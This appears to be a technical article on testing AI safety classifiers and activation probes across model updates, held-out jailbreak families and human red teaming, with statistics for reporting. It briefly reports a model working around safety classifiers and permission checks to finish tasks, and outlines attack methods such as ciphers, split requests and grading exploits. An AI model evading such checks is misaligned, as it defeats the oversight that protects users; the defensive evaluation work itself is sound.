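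The probes in both studies classify only the input, and neither study tests what happens when the underlying model changes. The Gemini researchers repeated some experiments on another model, Gemma-2 9B, but trained new probes for it. Some of Anthropic's test prompts came from attacks on Claude 3.5 models, but its probes used activations from the same Claude 3 model throughout. Neither study ran a finished probe, with its threshold unchanged, on the next version of the same model, although Wu and Wei assume that every new model needs a new probe.

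## Harm classifiers when the model that writes the replies changes

A new version of a chatbot's model can affect its safety classifiers in three ways. The replies may read differently, different attacks may get past the model's refusals, and a probe trained on the old model's activations may no longer fit the new model's. How much each change matters depends on the classifier's input.

| What changes | Classifiers affected | What to test again |
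|---|---|---|
| Style of the replies | Those that read replies | Recall and FPR on labelled replies from the new version |
| Attacks that succeed | All | Recall on attacks developed against the new version |
| Activations | Probes | Recall and FPR on the old labelled prompts, run through the new version |

A classifier that reads only the user's text scores the old test prompts the same after the update, so repeating the old test is pointless. The classifier still needs testing on new attacks.

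### When the replies read differently

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained detectors to recognise successful jailbreaks in one model's replies and tested them on another's. Their detector is a simple linear classifier fitted to the words in a reply, weighted by how rare they are. The table gives four of the model pairs.

| Trained on replies from | Tested on replies from | AUROC |
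|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

The detector trained on distilgpt2 scored between 0.62 and 0.82, depending on the model tested. Luo and Gowda conclude that transfer is stronger within a model family. However, the only within-family result they discuss is for two sizes of the same Qwen release, which are probably more alike than a model and its successor.

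The numbers are also very uncertain. Gemma's replies included only four successful jailbreaks, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.25. The difference between 0.82 and 0.52 could therefore come from two replies. The generators are unusual too. Distilgpt2 is a compressed version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that continues text and was not trained to refuse requests, and the Qwen models have only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

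Luo and Gowda found that the 50 features that counted most towards the detector labelling a reply a successful jailbreak included no words for harm, but many phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". The detector wrongly flagged a refusal to write a threatening message because the reply went on to offer a list of resources. If a new version of the model added such lists to its refusals, the detector would raise more false alarms even though the model had become no more harmful.

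Guard models are much stronger classifiers, but their results also vary with the model that wrote the reply. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They split one benchmark of replies to jailbreak prompts by which of ten models wrote each reply. Besides F1, they measured calibration error, the average difference between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. If a guard is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and 70% of them are right, the difference for that group is 25 percentage points.

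| Guard | Replies in its training data | F1, lowest to highest | Calibration error, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2–89.3% | 22.2–40.8% |
| Llama-Guard | Llama | 44.4–74.6% | 10.5–49.4% |
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0–94.5% | 9.2–37.3% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0–100% | 3.0–30.1% |

Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on replies from Llama 2. Its replies may be harder to classify, but Llama 2 may also have refused more of the attacks than the other models did. F1, like precision, depends on the share of replies that are harmful, so more refusals would lower it even if the replies were no harder to classify. Llama-Guard's results fit the refusal explanation, because its calibration error was lowest on Llama 2, as one would expect if most of the replies were obvious refusals.

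Liu and colleagues attribute the better results of WildGuard and the HarmBench guards to more varied training replies. The HarmBench guards had another advantage, because their developers had used this benchmark as validation data. WildGuard's results are better evidence for this explanation, although WildGuard also differs from the other guards in other ways.

A guard can also react to the request instead of judging only the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced the replies with a blank space, which cannot be harmful. On average, Llama-Guard3 gave the blank a 63% probability of being safe after a harmless request, but only 16% after a harmful one. Such a guard may flag refusals, so its false alarms could increase when a new version of the model that writes the replies refuses more often.

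### From human posts to model text

The change is larger when a classifier was trained only on human writing. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a self-harm classifier on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers. When they had a language model paraphrase the test posts, accuracy fell from 97.15% to 84.23%. Nearly all of the additional errors were misses, since recall fell from 96.03% to 69.85% while the FPR rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%.

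Zhang and Ren take this as proof that human and machine text differ. To check that the paraphrases kept the meaning, they compared embeddings, and more than 98% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. But in one example, the paraphrase leaves out most of a post about loneliness and still scores 0.91. Some paraphrases may have lost the passages that made the post recognisable, and people would need to relabel the paraphrases to rule this out.

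They also tested the classifier on 20,000 items from a company's chatbot logs, which contain both prompts and replies. The published rates imply these counts:

| Classifier | Self-harm items caught, of 89 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit posts | 32 | 74 | 99.35% |
| Retrained with log items | 83 | 18 | 99.88% |

The original classifier was 99.35% accurate but missed almost two-thirds of the self-harm items. Self-harm is so rare in the logs that a classifier that flagged nothing would have been 99.56% accurate. The logs differ from the Reddit posts in subject as well as authorship, so this test combines the first and third tiers.

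Zhang and Ren took harmless log items that the original classifier had flagged, put them in a third, neutral category, and retrained the classifier on all three categories. The large gain in recall is surprising, since the new examples were all harmless. The retrained classifier had also seen text from the logs during training, so the second row of the table is closer to a baseline result than to a test on unseen text.

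### When different attacks succeed

Updates also change which prompts can get harmful replies out of a model. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used an automated search to develop attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tried each attack on the other three generations. On average, 12.3% to 33.7% of the attacks succeeded on the generation they were developed against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded on another generation. The exact figures are uncertain because Mitra ran the search only three times per generation and the two models used to judge the replies often gave conflicting verdicts on whether a reply was harmful.

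When a new version of a model refuses more attacks, an old test set becomes unreliable in two ways. Suppose 300 attacks produced harmful replies from the old version, but only 50 of them do from the new one, which refuses the other 250. An output classifier that catches 45 of the 50 harmful replies has a recall of 90%. If the developer keeps the old labels, which count all 300 replies as harmful, its recall appears to be 15% because it correctly lets the 250 refusals through. Labelling the new replies fixes this but leaves only 50 harmful ones, so the margin of error on recall grows from about 3 to 8 percentage points.

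The test set also contains none of the attacks that people will develop against the new version, and more labelling can't fix that. Even an input classifier may miss these attacks, although its scores on the old ones haven't changed. The developer has to repeat the search for attacks on the new version and add any it finds to the second tier.

### Random noise and the 1° claim

A probe can fail after a model update even if the prompts and replies stay the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a change of about 1° in a model's embeddings reportedly reduces the AUROC of a toxicity classifier from 85% to 50%, while its average confidence falls by only 14%. The embeddings are the model's activations at the last token of a comment, scaled to vectors of length 1. The classifier is a logistic regression, which works like the linear probes described earlier.

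Sahoo and colleagues did not update a model. They left the classifier unchanged and added random noise to each test embedding z:

new embedding = (z + ε) / length of (z + ε)

Each of the 896 numbers in ε is random, with a standard deviation of σ. At σ = 0.02, every number changes very little, but the changes add up:

length of ε ≈ σ × √896 ≈ 0.02 × 29.9 ≈ 0.60

In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the embedding turns by about arctan(0.60), or 31°. The angle would be 1° only if the whole of ε had a length of 0.02. At σ = 0.028, where the paper gives an AUROC of 49.75%, the angle is about 40°. By the paper's formula, the classifier therefore failed after a large change in the embedding.

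Noise can reverse a logistic regression classifier's verdict without reducing its confidence. The classifier turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that a comment is toxic, so a toxic comment with a score of 2 gets a probability of 88%. If noise lowers the score by 4, to −2, the classifier is 88% confident that the comment is harmless. In the experiment, 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%, so an operator who monitored only average confidence could easily overlook the failure.

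Sahoo and colleagues also report that AUROC again fell to about 50% when they moved all the embeddings in one fixed direction. With a linear classifier, however, this shift adds the same amount to every score, so it leaves their order unchanged, and AUROC depends only on that order. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 should alter the order only slightly. The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction, which is a reason for caution about its other figures.

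The main objection is that random noise is a poor model of an update. The experiment drew new noise for every comment, so two nearly identical comments could move in opposite directions. Further training changes a model's weights, but the same new weights process every comment, so similar comments should move in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. They also leave open whether the problem is specific to logistic regression, the only kind of classifier they tested.

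### Probes moved between real versions

Tsatsos (2026) carried out the more realistic test in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: an assistant version and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

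Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rotated the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38° (calculated from the published cosines of 0.96 to 0.79). This is about as large as the rotation from the noise that supposedly reduced the toxicity classifier to chance performance, yet the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.011. Across all eight successors, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

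Tsatsos also found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. If a probe's direction stays the same while this one turns by an angle θ, the distance between the two groups along the probe shrinks to cos θ of its former size, which is 82% at 35°. For the reasoning models, the measured share was 88% to 98%, so most unsafe prompts still scored above most safe ones.

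*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a less favourable result, using updates made for the study. Duan trained probes for four properties on two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then either fine-tuned the models or compressed them by storing their weights less precisely (quantisation). After quantisation, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Across all updates, drops this large affected 57% of the combinations for probes that look for personal information, 36% for harmfulness probes and 8% for a probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

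The new activations still contained most of the information, since probes retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 combinations that Duan checked. Realignment takes less work than retraining. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and learns to convert the new activations into the old form. It repaired all 111 combinations that needed it, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or reached 0.70.

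The choice of layer and tokens may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Duan averaged over six fixed layers and used only the last token, whereas Tsatsos chose the best layer for each model and averaged over eight tokens. A probe in a well-chosen layer may be able to lose more separation before its ranking suffers.

### The same ranking with a threshold that no longer fits

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran the test missing from the Gemini and Anthropic studies. They set each trained probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version of a model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new version. They did this for 16 public updates, using two datasets for two of them, which gave 18 results. The table shows five of these. The first two rows use different prompts from the others,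 so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of before | Recall before, after | AUROC before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to assistant | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
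| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |

When Mistral-7B became an assistant, the probe's average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is an average of ratios, not the ratio of these averages.) The next Mistral update lowered the FPR, but the probe also caught only half as many harmful prompts. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in either case. Across all 18 results, the FPR at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one and stayed between these limits in seven. All the AUROC losses were well below 0.05, the threshold Duan uses for a large drop.

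An update can produce this pattern just by shifting all the scores by the same amount. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases the FPR from 1% to about 15%. The real updates often changed the spread of the scores as well. Shire and Kim could account for the change in FPR from the changes in average and spread, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90.5% of the 63 results they used to check this explanation.

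Updates from a base model to an assistant seem to be the most disruptive. The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine results in the first part of the study, which mostly concerns such updates, and in two of nine in the second part, where most updates started from an assistant. But the two parts also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not be the only reason for the difference. In three updates in the second part, including the one from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the text around the user's prompt changed along with the model.

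An operator can detect most of these failures by running stored harmless prompts through the new version and counting how many the probe flags. This needs no new labels, but it needs enough prompts. With 1,000 prompts and an FPR of 1%, the operator should expect about 10 flags, but chance alone can easily produce anything from 4 to 16, so a doubling to 20 is hard to recognise reliably. With 5,000 prompts, the expected number is 50 and the usual range is about 36 to 64, so a doubling to 100 would stand out.

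Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine results that Shire and Kim report for this repair. Realignment was less reliable at restoring the FPR. One version preserved AUROC, but at the old threshold the FPR was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases tested.

A new threshold restores the intended rate of false alarms, but not necessarily the old recall. For the Mistral base model that became an assistant, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after it with the new threshold. To find such a loss, the developer also has to run the labelled harmful prompts from the baseline test through the new version.

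## Constitutional Classifiers tested by held-out attacks and by people

Anthropic has several times paid people to look for attacks that work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. Sharma and colleagues describe the first version, from January 2025. Besides the results from human attackers, they report results on a fixed set of held-out attacks and on a sample of real traffic, but those two results come from a different system than the one people attacked.

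### Training data generated from rules

Training starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or using restricted chemicals, but allows explanations of common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. It also lists harmful requests from other fields that this classifier should let through, such as requests for help forging an ID.

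Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse, to write requests for every rule and then harmful and harmless replies. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers made altered copies by translating and rewording the texts, changing the system prompt and wrapping requests in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. They added ordinary harmless texts and trained one classifier on requests and another on replies.

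The jailbreak wrappers prepare the classifiers for the second tier, unseen attacks, and the allowed topics, ordinary texts and translations prepare them for the third, unfamiliar prompts. They are less prepared for the first tier, a new generator. The output classifier is trained on a helpful-only model's replies but has to classify those of the ordinary Claude model. Rewording makes the training replies more varied, but Sharma and colleagues don't test separately whether this helps with replies from a new model.

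The developers did test the effect of the allowed topics. Training on examples of these topics improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%, although the examples contain no attacks. A likely reason is that they set the thresholds by the number of false alarms. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry questions lower scores can use a lower threshold, which catches more attacks.

### A fixed set of held-out attacks

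For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues combined published jailbreaks, attacks found inside Anthropic, and transformations such as ciphers and translations. They applied these to ten questions about chemical weapons and kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Of these prompts, 5,681 used techniques that were not in the training augmentation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of these held-out attacks by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. Anthropic gives the corresponding attack success rates as 86% and 4.4%.

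The test was easier than a strict second-tier test because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, apparently including the held-out part, while keeping false alarms within set limits. They had only two thresholds to choose, so this probably made little difference. A greater limitation is that all the attacks concern the same ten questions, so the test covers many ways of asking but few subjects.

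The attacks were also new only to the input classifier. The output classifier reads Claude's replies, which may look ordinary even if the prompt used an unfamiliar cipher. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the new jailbreaks made Claude's answers worse and so more suspicious.

The output classifier runs while Claude is writing, so it can also catch a harmful reply too late. In a check of 10,000 attacks, it stopped 117 replies only after they had revealed harmful information.

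### People who could change their attacks

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why the paper gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000". Anthropic described the system to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

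A language model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the helpful-only model's average score. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers passed and could then try once more.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by this standard, though nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of a helpful-only model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

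Sharma and colleagues illustrate why the number of answers matters with a simplified calculation. They assume that someone completes one step of a process with a probability of 95% after a fully detailed answer and 50% after a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful participant, they assume fully detailed answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed ones for the rest:

chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

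For a 50-step process, this gives 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, compared with 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without safeguards. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no retries, so it exaggerates how much a few incomplete answers would hinder a persistent person.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or asked for very long answers that earned points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

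The prototype's main weakness was that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues later built an improved version that refused about 1.74%, and tested it on a random 10% of the participants' prompts. These prompts succeeded less often against it than against the prototype, where 0.5% had succeeded. But they were a fixed test set, because nobody had designed them to defeat the improved version.

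No universal jailbreak had been found at first, but Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one for the first generation of classifiers. They probably found it during the public challenge held after the paper came out, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder.

### False alarms on real traffic

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that number is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. They estimated that the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

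The classifiers affect people who ask about chemistry more than an average over all traffic would show, because few users ask such questions. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test.

### The 2026 successor

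Further attacks on the old design showed that attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer. These methods also make the model less capable. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find variants that reduce accuracy less.

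The successor, from January 2026, replaces the separate input and output classifiers with the exchange classifier described earlier. A probe in front of it passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues compare four stages of development. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

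| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that gets the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate in the table, but weak evidence that the final system improves on the old design. At the old design's rate, red teamers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, and one or none about 12% of the time.

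The campaigns also differed in their questions, their rewards and the Claude model behind the classifiers. Participants in the last two received sample questions with grading criteria, which may have made those systems easier to attack.

The result also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme for the two-classifier cascade found an attack that made the guarded model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

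Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate on one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records the classifier's verdicts without affecting users. Anthropic describes the rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two figures come from different rules, models and traffic. Compared with the newer implementation of the old design in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two stages before it. Its clearest advantage is its low computational overhead, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

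### Why the three tests can't replace one another

Developers can run the same held-out attacks after every change to a classifier and compare recall. But recall on a fixed set, even when whole attack families were left out of training, does not show how the classifier performs against someone who adapts to it. Kanwat (2026) tested a different guard in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. After training, held-out attack families succeeded only 0.8% to 1.6% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded on 47 of 50 items.

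Red teamers can adapt, and they also attack the software around the classifier. Their results are harder to compare because the number of successes depends on their skill, their time, the reward and the definition of success. Like any test made up only of attacks, red teaming doesn't measure false alarms.

Real traffic has a mix of requests that is hard to reproduce in a test set. But attacks are rare in it, and a missed attack looks like any other conversation the classifier allowed. The refusal rate may also differ slightly from the false positive rate, because some flagged conversations may be real attacks, and someone has to review them to find out.

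A developer can build a repeatable test from human attacks by keeping some attackers' work out of training. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had never used for training. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks got past their best probe. This tests whether the probe generalises to other people's methods, but the red teamers had not seen its responses and could not adapt to them. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need periodic human red teaming as well as synthetic tests, since those who rely on synthetic tests alone may overfit to them.

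### Testing again for new models

Anthropic discloses some testing for new releases. Its 2025 report on ASL-3 safeguards covers red teaming of earlier classifiers separately from automated tests and red teaming of the pre-release versions. These safeguards are for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), notes that safety classifiers triggered on 5% of a benchmark in that model's system card, down from 42%, while measures of robustness to attacks changed little.

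Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers internal and external tests of the cyber safeguards' resistance to attacks. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though it considers jailbreaks possible. The cyber system uses a probe followed by a language-model classifier. Its training data include attacks from automated red teaming, with an emphasis on long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent. The classifiers triggered consistently across all of Anthropic's cyber capability evaluations.

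The cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes the higher trigger rate to a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

Anthropic kept the biology safeguards it had used for Fable 5. If they include a probe, as the 2026 successor does, that probe still needs retesting on the new model.

The new model can also evade safeguards itself. In internal monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to complete a user's task. An archive of jailbreaks written by people would not test for this behaviour.

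## Reporting the results and what they permit one to claim

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to know how well it performed on each held-out group and how closely those groups resemble the content it will have to classify. The developer can provide most of this in one table and a short description of the data.

### One row for every held-out group

The table below is invented. It has a row for each generator, attack family or prompt distribution that the developer left out of training. Recall and FPR are at the frozen threshold, and the gaps are differences from the baseline in percentage points.

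| Tier | Held-out group | Items (harmful + harmless) | Recall (95% interval) | FPR | AUROC | Recall gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 2,000 + 2,000 | 95% (94–96) | 1.0% | 0.998 | | |
| First | Generator A | 1,000 + 1,000 | 92% (90–94) | 1.0% | 0.996 | 3 | 0.0 |
| First | Generator B | 1,000 + 1,000 | 90% (88–92) | 1.1% | 0.994 | 5 | −0.1 |
| First | Generator C | 1,000 + 1,000 | 88% (86–90) | 0.9% | 0.994 | 7 | 0.1 |
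| First | Generator D | 1,000 + 1,000 | 85% (83–87) | 1.2% | 0.990 | 10 | −0.2 |
| First | Generator E | 1,000 + 1,000 | 55% (52–58) | 0.8% | 0.963 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Second | Ciphers | 500 + 500 | 48% (44–52) | 1.0% | 0.946 | 47 | 0.0 |
| Second | Requests split over messages | 500 + 500 | 72% (68–76) | 1.2% | 0.978 | 23 | −0.2 |
| Third | Long documents | 500 + 500 | 93% (90–95) | 6.0% | 0.984 | 2 | −5.0 |
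| Third | Polish | 500 + 500 | 91% (88–93) | 2.0% | 0.992 | 4 | −1.0 |

A second table gives the mean and the worst group for each tier.

| Tier | Mean recall | Worst recall | Mean FPR | Worst FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 55% (generator E) | 1.0% | 1.2% (generator D) |
| Second | 60% | 48% (ciphers) | 1.1% | 1.2% (split requests) |
| Third | 92% | 91% (Polish) | 4.0% | 6.0% (long documents) |

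The worst group can differ between recall and FPR, as it does here in every tier. A group can also be the worst by chance. Because there are only 1,000 harmless items, generator D's FPR of 1.2% is not evidence that D is unusual. But chance can't explain generator E's recall, which is far below all the others.

The tables mean little without a description of the data. The developer should list:

- the generators behind the training and test data, with versions and dates
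- the attack families in the training data and those held out, with the technique each one uses
- the sources of the prompts, with their languages and lengths
- the rule for setting the threshold and the data used to set it
- everything used for tuning, including any held-out group whose results influenced a later version of the classifier

Exact counts matter too, as does the unit they refer to. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, but readers can't calculate it from the card.

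### Why five generators count as five observations

The first tier in the invented table contains 5,000 harmful items, of which the classifier caught 4,100. If the developer pools them, the margin of error is very small:

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 5,000) ≈ 0.011, or about ±1 point

This margin applies to recall on more texts from the same five generators, but not to recall on texts from a sixth. Another thousand texts from generator A would make the estimate for A more precise without adding any information about generators the developer hasn't tested.

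For a claim about new generators, the sample consists of five numbers: 92, 90, 88, 85 and 55. Their mean is again 82, and their standard deviation is 15.3. The margin of error is then:

2.78 × 15.3 / √5 ≈ 19 points

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of how much generators vary. This margin applies to the average recall over many new generators. Operators usually want to know the recall on one particular new generator, and for that the same method gives a margin of about ±47 points.

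An interval of 82 ± 19 runs from 63% to 101%, but recall can't exceed 100%. The formula assumes that recall across generators follows a bell curve, whereas four of these generators have similar recall and the fifth has far lower recall. The interval is therefore crude, though it shows how little we can conclude from five generators.

Even with a better formula, the five generators would not be a random sample. The developer probably chose models that were popular or easy to run, and the next generator will be newer than all of them. The results support a statement such as "recall was between 55% and 92% on five named generators, compared with 95% in the baseline", but not "the classifier catches 82% of harmful content from new generators".

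### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap estimates uncertainty across groups without assuming a bell curve. For the five generators it works as follows:

1. Draw five generators at random from the five, with replacement, so that one may appear twice and another not at all.
2. Keep all the items from each generator drawn, and calculate the mean recall.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times or so.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

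Resampling whole generators accounts for the fact that the classifier tends to get texts from the same generator right or wrong together. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual texts, would again give an interval of about ±1 point.

The cluster bootstrap gives a range of about 68% to 90% here. The range can't exceed 100%, and it extends further below the mean than above it, as expected with a single bad result. But it is probably too narrow, because about a third of the draws leave out generator E and no draw can contain a generator worse than E. With so few groups, the five separate results are more informative than any interval.

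Items within a group can also depend on one another. If a developer puts 40 harmful questions into 25 attack templates each, the 1,000 prompts contain only 40 different subjects. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of items per cluster, and ρ measures how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. The same formula applies to the five generators, where m is 1,000 and the recalls imply a ρ of about 0.15. As evidence about generators in general, the 5,000 items are therefore equivalent to about 32 independent ones.

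### What a single average hides

Some benchmarks reduce all the shifts to one number. Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IndicDetect*, tested eight detectors of machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Their generalisation score for a detector is:

G = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / 3

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the detector's macro-F1 scores on new domains, new generators and new attacks, which correspond roughly to the third, first and second tiers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for human and machine-written text. The table compares XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a language model trained for the task, with LRR, a statistical method that needs only a threshold.

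| Detector and language | New domains | New generators | Attacks | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large, Telugu | 95.70 | 96.25 | 96.22 | 96.06 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Large, Hindi | 97.04 | 97.15 | 61.32 | 85.17 |
| LRR, Hindi | 87.17 | 75.46 | 70.88 | 77.84 |

XLM-RoBERTa-Large has an average score of 85.17 for Hindi, which puts it in the benchmark's top category, starting at 85. But it does badly on attacked text, where the lower-ranked LRR beats it by more than nine points. Someone who expects evasion might therefore prefer LRR, even though XLM-RoBERTa-Large has the higher average.

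Each part of the score is an average. The attack result averages over seven kinds of attack, including paraphrasing, misspelling and added spaces, so the result for the worst of them may be well below 61.32.

The failure does not show up in AUROC at all. XLM-RoBERTa-Large has an AUROC of 99.37% on the attacked Hindi texts, and Devalla and colleagues call the model resilient on that basis. Here too, the main problem must be the threshold.

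### When a test finds no misses

A classifier that catches all 300 harmful items in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of a perfect result on 300 independent items is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the miss rate could be as high as about 1%. When a test finds no misses, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items.

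The same calculation for groups gives a much weaker result. Suppose a classifier had recall above 80% on all five generators in a test. Even if the five were a random sample, recall could still be below 80% on up to 45% of all generators, because a sample of five would then miss all of those generators about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Kaur's "claims ladder", published in July 2026, gives the number of items a test needs before a perfect result justifies a given claim. Kaur designed it for tests of whether a model produces harmful answers, but the same arithmetic applies to harmful items that a classifier misses. The table shows most of the ladder in terms of missed items.

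| Claim after a test with no misses | Miss rate of 1% | Miss rate of 0.1% | Miss rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is below a calculated limit | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the higher miss rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A classifier this bad would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
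| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The rows about odds compare two possibilities: that the miss rate is the one at the top of the column, or that it is half as high. For the first column, these are 1% and 0.5%. A perfect result on n items multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

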